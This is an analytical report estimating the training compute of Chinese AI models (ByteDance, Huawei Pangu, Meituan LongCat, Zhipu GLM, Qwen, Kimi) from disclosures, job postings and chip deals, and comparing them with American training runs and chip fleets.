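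*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) describes a ByteDance advertisement for an engineer to speed up its main system for running language models with Nvidia's software. Another advertisement favoured applicants who had worked with Chinese chips, including on large-scale training. ByteDance therefore still uses Nvidia chips to run its models and is exploring alternatives. The advertisements do not give the size of any cluster.

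### The reported 10-trillion-parameter model

In August 2026 two news organisations reported that ByteDance was working on a much larger model. On 6 August, 晚点 LatePost's *“大力出奇迹”！报道：字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，争取领先位置* reported that the company was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. Seed 2.0 had made little impression on the market, and ByteDance hoped to get ahead of its competitors by training a model several times as large as theirs. One person close to Seed said the plan was "like a gamble".

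A day later, the Financial Times reported that the model could have as many as 10 trillion parameters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026). The Financial Times cited three people who said that pretraining had begun, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). Pretraining usually takes three to six months, and the model's exact size would become clear only later. ByteDance had not responded when 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) appeared that evening.

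The two reports are not fully consistent, since one describes a discussion and the other a run in progress. Developers normally decide a model's size before they start the main run, because it determines how they divide the model among the chips. The undecided size suggests that ByteDance was still running preliminary tests in August. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reported an internal restructuring two weeks later, which is consistent with a serious project but does not show that the main run had started.

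A model of this size is technically feasible. 华尔街见闻 points out that in 2021 Nvidia ran training steps for a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 3,072 A100s. Such a model takes more arithmetic per token than a sparse one with 10 trillion parameters and 400 billion active. The compute for a full run would depend on how many parameters are active and how much text ByteDance uses:

| Active parameters | Compute for 20 trillion tokens | Compute for 40 trillion tokens |
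|---|---|---|
| 200 billion (2%) | 2.4e25 FLOP | 4.8e25 FLOP |
| 300 billion (3%, similar to DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 3.6e25 FLOP | 7.2e25 FLOP |
| 400 billion (4%, similar to Qwen3.8-Max) | 4.8e25 FLOP | 9.6e25 FLOP |

If completed, the run would probably be the largest known in China, though slightly below 1e26 FLOP. To reach 7.2e25 FLOP, ByteDance would need about 13,700 Blackwell chips for 90 days at 30% utilisation, or half as many for 180 days. If the main run began around early August, three to six months of pretraining would end between November 2026 and February 2027. With 5 trillion parameters and the same proportions, all the figures in the table would be half as large.

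### ByteDance's chips outside China

ByteDance may have access to enough chips for such a run. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian cloud provider, on a plan to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* puts the likely hardware cost at more than $2.5 billion and reports that ByteDance wanted the chips partly for AI research and development outside China. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* identifies the systems as 500 GB200 NVL72 racks, which at 72 chips each hold 36,000.

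The following table shows what the planned cluster could do if ByteDance used every chip for one training run. No public evidence shows that ByteDance has carried out such a run. The calculation uses the B200's 16-bit peak rate.

| Utilisation | Compute in 90 days | Time to reach 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3e26 FLOP | 71 days |
| 30% | 1.9e26 FLOP | 48 days |
| 40% | 2.5e26 FLOP | 36 days |

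At 30% utilisation, the full cluster could finish a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in under two days, but ByteDance would probably divide the chips among experiments, training and answering users' questions. A single run on all of them would also require a fast network connecting all 500 racks, and utilisation usually falls as a cluster grows.

It is unclear how much of the cluster exists. In March the plan was still conditional, and Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aolani had grown considerably by September. Aolani (2026) announced that it would add 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. It must have already installed or ordered the other 26,000 or so. At 30% utilisation, 26,000 Blackwells could perform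 1.4e26 FLOP in 90 days.

Aolani's electricity figures are consistent with roughly the planned number of chips. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that the company had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia in 2026. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 36,000 chips would draw 72 megawatts. But neither announcement names ByteDance, and Aolani has other customers, so the power and chip totals don't show how many of the chips ByteDance can use.

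The evidence for a smaller cluster in Norway is better. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes filings by Nscale, a British cloud company that was preparing to list its shares in the United States. Nscale had a contract to give Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, access to more than 2,000 B200s. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and a company preparing to list has strong legal reasons to describe its largest customer's contract accurately. At 30% utilisation, 2,000 B200s could perform 1.0e25 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used.

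The US rule against remote access by Chinese companies led Moonshot to give up its deal in Indonesia and could also prevent ByteDance from using all its planned capacity in Malaysia.

### Ant Group and Tencent

Unemployment Labs estimates that Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group trained Ling-3.1-flash on 1,100–1,650 Blackwell chips. Both ends of that range imply about 6.7e24 FLOP at 35% utilisation, with 1,100 chips running for 90 days or 1,650 for 60 days. If Unemployment Labs' inputs are correct, the model took roughly as much compute as GLM-5.

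For Tencent, the group's match with Hopper gives the type of chip but not the size of any cluster.

### Whether a Chinese run has passed 5e25 FLOP

No credible public estimate appears to put a finished Chinese training run above 5e25 FLOP. Among the models with known active parameters, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 are the most likely to have exceeded that, because they need the most compute per token. Qwen3.8-Max would have needed 88 trillion tokens to reach 5e25 FLOP in pretraining, almost two and a half times Alibaba's largest disclosed figure of 36 trillion. Even if Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens and then used the same amount of compute again for reinforcement learning, the total would be about 4e25 FLOP.

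Anyone who used total parameters by mistake would get 5.2e26 FLOP for Qwen3.8-Max and 36 trillion tokens, 25 times the correct result.

No larger run is known, and the obstacle is the number of chips needed rather than the cost. A run of 1e26 FLOP on H800s at 30% utilisation would take 94 million GPU-hours, which would occupy 43,000 H800s for 90 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $187 million, about 1% of what Alibaba and Tencent together invested in AI in one quarter. ByteDance's plan for Malaysia would remove the obstacle, since 36,000 Blackwells have the arithmetic capacity of about 82,000 H800s.

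A missing compute estimate is weaker evidence against a very large training run for ByteDance than for the other companies. Outsiders can rule out such a run for Qwen3.8-Max with some confidence because they know its active parameter count and can judge how much training text is plausible. They know neither figure for Doubao, so ByteDance could have trained a model with more than 5e25 FLOP without any public evidence of its size.

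## Large models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese developers that cannot get enough Nvidia chips can train on chips made in China, most of which come from Huawei's Ascend line. Many finished models run on these chips, but pretraining is much harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. In mid-June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported no known case of a developer pretraining one of China's top models on Chinese chips. Two weeks later, the food-delivery company Meituan announced one. Huawei had described large pretraining runs on its own chips more than a year earlier, but they attracted little notice.

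### Huawei's Pangu Ultra

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), a technical report from Huawei, describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters that the company pretrained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. Every parameter is active, so the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 135e9 × 13.2e12, or about 1.1e25 FLOP. That is more than three times the compute for DeepSeek-V3 and 28% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, close to Huawei's own figure of 29%. Later training stages included reinforcement learning with software Huawei built for Ascend, so the company seems to have used its own chips throughout.

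Despite the extra compute, Pangu Ultra beat V3 on only some tests. In Huawei's own comparison of the base models, Pangu Ultra was ahead on most general English tests and all the Chinese ones. But it scored 79.1 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 87.5 for V3, and Huawei concedes that it was also behind on code and mathematics.

Huawei reports utilisation of about 43% at first and over 52% after further work on its software. Both figures are higher than V3's 35%, but Huawei was training a dense model, which is easier. The links between its servers carried 25 gigabytes per second for each chip, half as much as DeepSeek's. But an Ascend chip computes much more slowly than an H800, so it has less data to exchange in the same time.

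Some of the report's details can be tested against one another. Huawei trained 128 copies of the model in parallel and spread each copy over 64 chips, which accounts for all 8,192. The 64 chips formed a pipeline of eight stages. For most of the run, each training step used 2,048 texts, or 16 per copy. A pipeline is idle while it fills and empties, and the idle share is:

Idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + texts per copy)

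This gives an idle share of 7 ÷ 23, or 30.4%, and Huawei reports 30.45%. Huawei then divided each chip's layers into six smaller groups, which cut the filling and emptying time to a sixth. That should reduce the idle share to 6.8%, which matches the report. The chip count, batch size and pipeline layout are consistent with each other, although they all come from Huawei.

The utilisation is harder to check because Huawei's account of the training system doesn't give the training time or the chip version. Each chip's 64 gigabytes of memory is consistent with the Ascend 910B, which has a 16-bit peak of roughly 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant. The table shows how long training would have taken on 8,192 of these chips.

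| Assumed peak (trillion operations per second) | Time at 43% utilisation | Time at 52% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | 125 days | 104 days |
| 320 | 110 days | 91 days |
| 400 | 88 days | 73 days |

Nearly all of these durations fall within the usual two to four months, so the claimed utilisation is believable. Start and end dates would allow a proper test. Huawei sells Ascend chips and gains from showing that they can train large models. But it also has easier access to them than anyone else, so there is little reason to doubt that it used them.

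### Pangu Ultra MoE

A month later Huawei described a mixture-of-experts model in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The model has 718 billion parameters. Its design implies that about 39 billion are active if 58 of its 61 layers contain experts, as in DeepSeek-V3. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and simulated its performance on the 910B.

Spreading a token's experts over many chips was difficult on Ascend, as it was for DeepSeek on the H800. Huawei's first attempt, on about 4,000 chips, reached 18.9% utilisation and processed 610,000 tokens per second. Its engineers then separated the slow traffic between servers from the fast traffic inside them, overlapped both with computation, and moved experts between chips when some had too much work. With these changes, 6,000 chips reached 30% utilisation and processed 1.46 million tokens per second. Throughput per chip and utilisation both rose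 by a factor of 1.6, so the two measurements are consistent.

Huawei's 30% is probably not comparable with DeepSeek's 35%, because Huawei probably included attention in its figure. At an assumed peak of 320 trillion operations per second, 1.46 million tokens per second works out to 18% by the simple rule, or 27% if all the attention arithmetic for texts of 8,192 tokens is counted.

Token rate is a better basis for comparison. Huawei's cluster processed 126 billion tokens a day, while DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s processed 273 billion with a model of similar size. Each H800 was about six times as fast as each Ascend chip. Huawei's cluster would have taken 117 days to pretrain on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. A run of that size was therefore feasible on Ascend in 2025, but it would have needed about three times as many chips and twice as much time as on H800s.

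### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion training tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that gives about 1.0e25 FLOP, nearly the same as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Pangu Ultra. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports over 30 trillion training tokens, which would lower the estimate to 8.6e24 FLOP.

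According to the model card, Meituan carried out the full training run and large-scale deployment "entirely on AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is a group of servers joined by fast links. Meituan's Chinese-language announcement describes a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, a detail about origin that the terms "ASIC" and "superpod" don't convey.

数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) quotes Meituan as saying that pretraining took a little over a month on more than 50,000 chips. Meituan also reports a steady rate of more than 1 trillion tokens a day, at which 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. This is consistent with the stated duration, but leaves little time for slow periods or repairs unless the steady rate was well above 1 trillion. A 35-day run on 50,000 chips would use 42 million chip-hours. An early version of the model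 card gives only "millions of accelerator-hours".

The speed per chip is close to what Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE:

| Run | Chips | Tokens per chip per second | Useful operations per chip per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | 243 | 5.7e13 |
| LongCat-2.0 | about 50,000 Chinese chips | 231 | 6.7e13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 1,543 | 3.4e14 |

This consistency makes Meituan's account more believable. An invented chip count or duration could easily have implied a speed that no Chinese chip had reached. At V3's speed per chip, about 10,000 H800s could have done the same work in the same time.

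Meituan did not name its supplier, but the evidence points to Huawei. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reports that Meituan used Huawei's software for communication between chips, and 数智前线's own sources say the cluster uses Ascend chips. According to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a second-hand summary of Meituan's technical account, outsiders have inferred that the chips were Ascend 910Cs, each of which combines two processors of the 910B's class. Assuming a peak of 320 trillion operations per second per processor, LongCat's utilisation was about 21% if Meituan counted each processor as a chip, or about half that if it counted whole 910Cs. Meituan says it raised utilisation 1.5-fold, but the announcement gives no absolute figure.

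Meituan began preparing for this run in 2023 with clusters of about a thousand Chinese chips, according to 赵 (2026), in *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？*. An industry source told 赵 that Chinese clusters are less stable than Nvidia's and lack many ready-made routines. Meituan's engineers wrote their own routines for attention and for sending tokens to experts, and rewrote basic ones to make them more accurate. They also automated recovery from faults and cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%. Meituan says it never had to roll the model back to an earlier state.

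Unemployment Labs reported finding no Nvidia pattern in the published weights, which fits Meituan's account. A developer can hide the pattern, though Meituan had little reason to do so in June because the detection method became public only in November. A match with the random numbers that Ascend chips generate would be much stronger evidence, but nobody appears to have published one.

In November Meituan released LongCat-2.5, with the same numbers of total and active parameters. 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026) reports that Meituan had less than 80 gigabytes of memory to work with on each Chinese chip, and that rearranging the work nearly doubled the speed of fine-tuning on long texts. This is evidence of post-training on Chinese chips, but it does not show whether Meituan pretrained a new base model.

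### Later training and smaller models

Some reports of training on Chinese chips concern only post-training. DeepSeek adapted V4-Pro to Ascend, and a team in Shenzhen then used a cluster of Ascend 910Cs to post-train all 1.6 trillion of its parameters. 赵 reports that the team completed more than 1,500 training steps without interruption, at a utilisation above 30%. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also covers post-training of the V4 models on an Ascend superpod. Post-training a model this large is a serious test of memory and communication, but the Shenzhen run was much shorter than Kimi K2's pretraining, which took about 231,000 steps.

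A 数智前线 article lists several other developers that have trained models on Chinese chips. iFlytek, a speech-technology company, trained its Spark models on Ascend chips, starting with a cluster of about 10,000. Its Spark V3.5 was the first model on the scale of 100 billion parameters trained on a cluster of Chinese chips. Baidu trained versions of its Ernie model, including Ernie 5.1, on its own Kunlun chips, after switching on a cluster of 34,000 in April 2025. The article does not give the token counts needed to estimate compute for either company's models. Moore Threads, a Chinese chipmaker, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained RoboBrain 2.5, an 8-billion-parameter model for robots, on about 1,000 chips.

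| Model | Chinese chips used | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascend | Pretraining and post-training |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | Pretraining and post-training |
| LongCat-2.0 | over 50,000, probably Ascend | Pretraining, post-training and serving users |
| Spark V3.5 | Ascend, number for this model unclear | Training, stages not specified |
| Ernie 5.1 | Kunlun, number for this model unclear | Training, stages not specified |
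| RoboBrain 2.5 | about 1,000 from Moore Threads | All training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Shenzhen team's version | Ascend 910C, number unclear | Post-training only |

### GLM-Image and the evidence from job advertisements

Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generation model with 16 billion parameters, in early 2026. In a job advertisement that Wu and colleagues found in their study for Epoch AI, Zhipu describes the model as "trained entirely on domestic chips". The wording covers every stage of training, but the run must have been small compared with those for the main GLM models. Even if Zhipu had trained all 16 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the compute would have been about 1e24 FLOP, a seventh of GLM-5's.

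Wu and colleagues read more than 1,600 advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. Their best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pretrain large ones. They name two other uses, post-training large models and training small ones such as GLM-Image, which they think is 10 to 100 times smaller than the developers' largest models.

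Job advertisements are useful evidence because companies have to describe the work accurately enough to attract the right engineers. They show which chips a company uses or wants to use but, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, not how many it has or how it divides them between training and serving users. Their sample also leaves out Huawei, Meituan, iFlytek and Baidu, the four companies with the strongest claims to have trained large language models on Chinese chips. Wu and colleagues published their findings six days before Meituan released LongCat-2.0. Their conclusion is reasonable for the six companies they studied, but applying it to Chinese developers in general requires an exception for LongCat-2.0.

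### The claim that GLM-5.1 used 100,000 Ascend chips

Zhipu is also widely said to pretrain large models on Chinese chips. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* (2026), a newsletter article from April, states twice, without citing a source, that Zhipu trained GLM-5.1 on 100,000 Ascend 910B chips. No statement by Zhipu appears to support the number, and the company's technical report on GLM-5 does not name the training chips. Other figures in the newsletter are inconsistent. It first puts China's official computing capacity at about six times the total of a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and later at 6,000 times.

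A cluster of that size would have been more than large enough. GLM-5.1 probably shares the base model of GLM-5, whose training took about 6.8e24 FLOP. The table shows how long that training would take on 910Bs running at the speed Huawei measured for Pangu Ultra MoE, which has almost as many active parameters as GLM-5.

| Ascend 910B chips | Time for GLM-5's pretraining |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 138 days |
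| 23,000 | 60 days |
| 50,000 | 28 days |
| 100,000 | 14 days |

Zhipu would therefore have needed about 23,000 chips to finish in two months. It could in principle have used 100,000 chips for two weeks, or for longer at lower utilisation. But that would have been an odd choice, because larger clusters are harder to keep running and Zhipu would have needed twice as many chips as Meituan for a run smaller than Meituan's.

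Zhipu could hardly have afforded to keep a cluster of 100,000 chips. It paid outside computing providers $216 million in the year to June 2025, which would have covered that many chips for the full year only at a price of about $0.25 per chip-hour. Its spending may have risen before GLM-5, but it would have had to increase several-fold to pay for the cluster.

The other evidence also suggests that the claim is wrong. The newest GLM weights that Unemployment Labs could read match Nvidia's Hopper chips. Zhipu could have created the starting weights on Hopper chips and then moved the run to Ascend, but this would have meant switching both software and hardware for no obvious benefit. In June, two months after the newsletter appeared, Shen still knew of no top Chinese model pretrained on domestic chips. Zhipu's job advertisement is perhaps the most telling evidence. It promotes a 16-billion-parameter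 image model, but if Zhipu had trained its 744-billion-parameter flagship on Chinese chips, it would have had a much more impressive achievement to advertise.

The claim may have come from confusion with GLM-Image, or with Zhipu's work to make GLM-5 run on Ascend chips. Zhipu may well use Ascend chips to serve GLM-5.1 or for part of its post-training, but there is no good evidence that it pretrained the model on them, and no evidence for the figure of 100,000.

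## How the Chinese runs compare with American ones

The largest Chinese training runs that outsiders can estimate used roughly 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP. Analysts usually compare them with American runs above 1e26 FLOP, a level that xAI's Grok 3 probably passed in early 2025. Most leading American developers don't disclose parameter counts or training tokens, so estimates for American models are generally less certain than those for Chinese models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP. The gap between individual runs is therefore smaller than many analysts believed, but American companies still have far more chips and spend far more on computing.

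### Where the American estimates came from

Before releasing Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk wrote that its pretraining had taken "10X more compute than Grok 2". Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* infers from the timing that xAI used its Colossus cluster of about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 3.5e26 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take 117 days to do that much computation. This is close to the upper end of the usual two to four months, so the estimate is plausible.

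Epoch AI rates this estimate "likely", meaning it is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of ten, or between 3.5e25 and 3.5e27 FLOP. If the errors are lognormally distributed, there is about an 80% chance that Grok 3 used more than 1e26 FLOP. The cluster size rules out the top of the range, because 100,000 H100s would need more than a year at full speed to perform 3.5e27 FLOP.

The estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is weaker. Epoch AI scaled up its Grok 3 figures using xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague". It arrived at 246 million H100-hours, which would cost about $490 million at roughly $2 an hour. Epoch AI lists the compute as 5e26 FLOP and grades it "speculative", with a range spanning a factor of 31.

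Those two figures for Grok 4 are hard to reconcile. Performing 5e26 operations in 246 million H100-hours would require 57% utilisation, which is near the limit of what large pretraining runs achieve and far above normal for reinforcement learning. At 35% utilisation, the same hours would give 3.1e26 FLOP. Either the compute estimate is somewhat high, or xAI did part of the training in 8-bit. Grok 4 probably exceeded 1e26 FLOP in either case, and in July 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run.

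Epoch AI has better evidence about the cluster used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, than about the model's training compute. It assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. At 35% utilisation, the smallest cluster and shortest run give 1.1e26 FLOP, and the largest cluster and longest run give 4.9e26. At 20%, the lower figure falls to 6.2e25, so GPT-4.5 probably, but not certainly, used more than 1e26 FLOP.

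OpenAI then used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is 6.6e25 FLOP. Epoch AI attributes the decrease mainly to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training, and expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models but does not appear to have published compute figures for them.

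### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Epoch AI's data contain no compute estimates for Claude 4 or later models. Its estimates for earlier Claude models were well below 1e26 FLOP, such as 3.3e25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other analysts guessed higher figures for the newer models.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to an OpenAI proposal to pace AI development using pretraining loss, or prediction error. On the same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP, and that some took much less.

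The limit apparently covers reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish clarified this on X. If the limit covered only pretraining, Anthropic could have used far more compute in total without exceeding it.

McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not list the models below 1e26. Small models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, also count as much toward "most" as large ones. Vladimir Nesov, who had earlier underestimated Kimi K3's active parameters, wrote that the statement is compatible with larger runs for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He thinks the frontier models below 1e26 are more likely to be earlier versions of Opus.

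Nesov also lowered his own estimate for the Opus 4 series. He had guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 78 trillion tokens and 3.0e26 FLOP by the usual rule. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and 7.3e25 FLOP. He had to reduce both inputs to stay under the limit, and he has no direct evidence for either. Under the new guess, Opus would still have more than four times as many active parameters as K3.

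Another uncertainty is that Anthropic may have built some models by training older ones further, as Nesov suspects. For such models, Epoch AI includes the compute used to train the original base model, as the total for Kimi K2.5 above does. If Anthropic counted only the additional training, its models could be below 1e26 FLOP by its own count and above it by Epoch AI's.

Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms, which he says have contributed more than compute to recent progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments.

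Anthropic published the pretraining loss of its models, from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. These numbers cannot be converted into compute, because better data and algorithms also reduce loss. Pretraining loss also does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while o3 scored 149.

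Anthropic's statement is self-reported, like the Chinese figures, and no outsider has checked it. The company benefits from appearing efficient, and McCandlish said he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But he also used the disclosure to argue for a stricter legal threshold that would cover more Claude models, and he acknowledged that revealing the information hurts Anthropic competitively. The statement also gives only an upper limit, and the true figure could easily be far below it.

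The disclosure casts doubt on extrapolations from the estimates for Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, but it does not change the evidence for those estimates, since none of them relies on Claude. Epoch AI had projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If a leading American company trained most of its 2026 models below that level, the true number may be considerably lower.

### The runs side by side

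The next table lists the main Chinese estimates alongside the American ones. "Disclosed inputs" means the developer published both the active parameters and the training tokens, so compute can be calculated with the usual rule. These figures cover pretraining and are usually somewhat low, because the rule omits part of attention. The factors in the last column are Epoch AI's 90% ranges.

| Model | Country | Date | Compute (FLOP) | Basis | Uncertainty |
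|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | Disclosed inputs | Slightly low |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3e24 | Disclosed inputs | Slightly low |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | Estimate | Factor of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3e25 | Estimate | Factor of 10 |
| GPT-4.5 | US | February 2025 | 1.1e26–4.9e26 | Estimate from cluster and duration | Wider if utilisation was not 35% |
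| Pangu Ultra | China | April 2025 | 1.1e25 | Disclosed inputs | Slightly low |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | China | April 2025 | 4.8e24 | Disclosed inputs | Slightly low |
| Kimi K2 | China | July 2025 | 3.0e24 | Disclosed inputs | Slightly low |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | Estimate scaled up from Grok 3 | Factor of 31 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | US | August 2025 | 4.9e24 | Estimate | Factor of 3 |
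| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | Estimate | Factor of 31 |
| GLM-5 | China | early 2026 | 6.8e24 | Disclosed inputs | Slightly low |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | April 2026 | 9.7e24 | Disclosed inputs | Low, with elaborate post-training left out |
| LongCat-2.0 | China | June 2026 | 8.6e24–1.0e25 | Disclosed inputs | Two reported token counts |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 9.4e24–2.5e25 | Estimate, tokens guessed | 15–40 trillion tokens |
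| Qwen3.8-Max | China | August 2026 | 1.1e25–2.9e25 | Estimate, tokens guessed | 20–50 trillion tokens |
| Qwen4-Max | China | November 2026 | 8.5e24–2.1e25 | Estimate, tokens guessed | 20–50 trillion tokens |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | US | 2026 | under 1e26 | Upper bound from the developer | No lower bound or model totals |

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was 3.3e24 FLOP. The central estimate for Grok 3, which came out two months later, is about 106 times that, and 1e26 FLOP is about 30 times that. 1e26 FLOP is 11 times Kimi K3's compute if K3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 4 times if it was trained on 40 trillion. It is between 3.5 and 9 times Qwen3.8-Max's compute.

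These ratios use 1e26 FLOP as a round number. A Claude model trained with 5e25 FLOP would have used only two to five times as much compute as K3. Anthropic's limit also includes reinforcement learning, while K3's range covers only pretraining. In the earlier illustration, reinforcement learning added 2.1e24 FLOP for K3. With 20 trillion pretraining tokens, that would bring K3's total to 1.5e25 FLOP, about one-seventh of 1e26.

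The Chinese runs look closer in size to older American ones. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP according to Epoch AI, so K3 probably took between half as much and slightly more. Some American runs are also small. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about as much compute as Qwen3-235B-A22B.

Compute for Chinese training runs has grown more slowly than the historical trend at the frontier. In the 19 months from V3 to K3, the training compute of these leading open Chinese models rose by a factor of three to eight. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 13-fold over 19 months. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that American runs may also have fallen behind this trend.

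The comparison depends heavily on which American model is chosen. Grok 3 used about 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks it scored 138.7, against 136.5 for V3's March 2025 update, and their error ranges overlap. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. The 100-fold difference in compute is therefore a poor measure of how far DeepSeek was behind. On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

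### The gap in fleets

The American advantage is much larger in total chips than in individual runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving users. It converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The last column below shows how long a 1e26 FLOP run would take at 30% utilisation if a company used its whole fleet, which no company would do.

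| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Time for 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 2.2 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 3.3 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.9 days |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 6.3 days |

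The figure for OpenAI is the best supported because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the estimate divides the power added each year among new chips, assuming that OpenAI's mix of new chips matched the mix Nvidia sold that year.

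OpenAI's spending provides a rough check on the size of its fleet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its fleet grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents that year, an average of about 1.06 million. Running that many for a year takes 9.3 billion chip-hours, so OpenAI would have paid about $1.70 per chip-hour, which is a reasonable price.

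The other estimates are less certain. Epoch AI bases its Anthropic estimate partly on an internal memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Google and Meta own their chips but do not disclose how many their AI labs use.

The explorer does not cover Chinese developers, so this comparison uses figures from earlier sections. In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder reportedly mentioned roughly 20,000 H-series GPUs. If those were as fast as H100s, Anthropic's fleet five months earlier was 60 times as large and OpenAI's was 87 times as large. Zhipu's and MiniMax's research bills would each have covered renting less than 2% of Anthropic's fleet for a year. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would equal about 7% of Anthropic's fleet, but it is only part of the computing power ByteDance can use.

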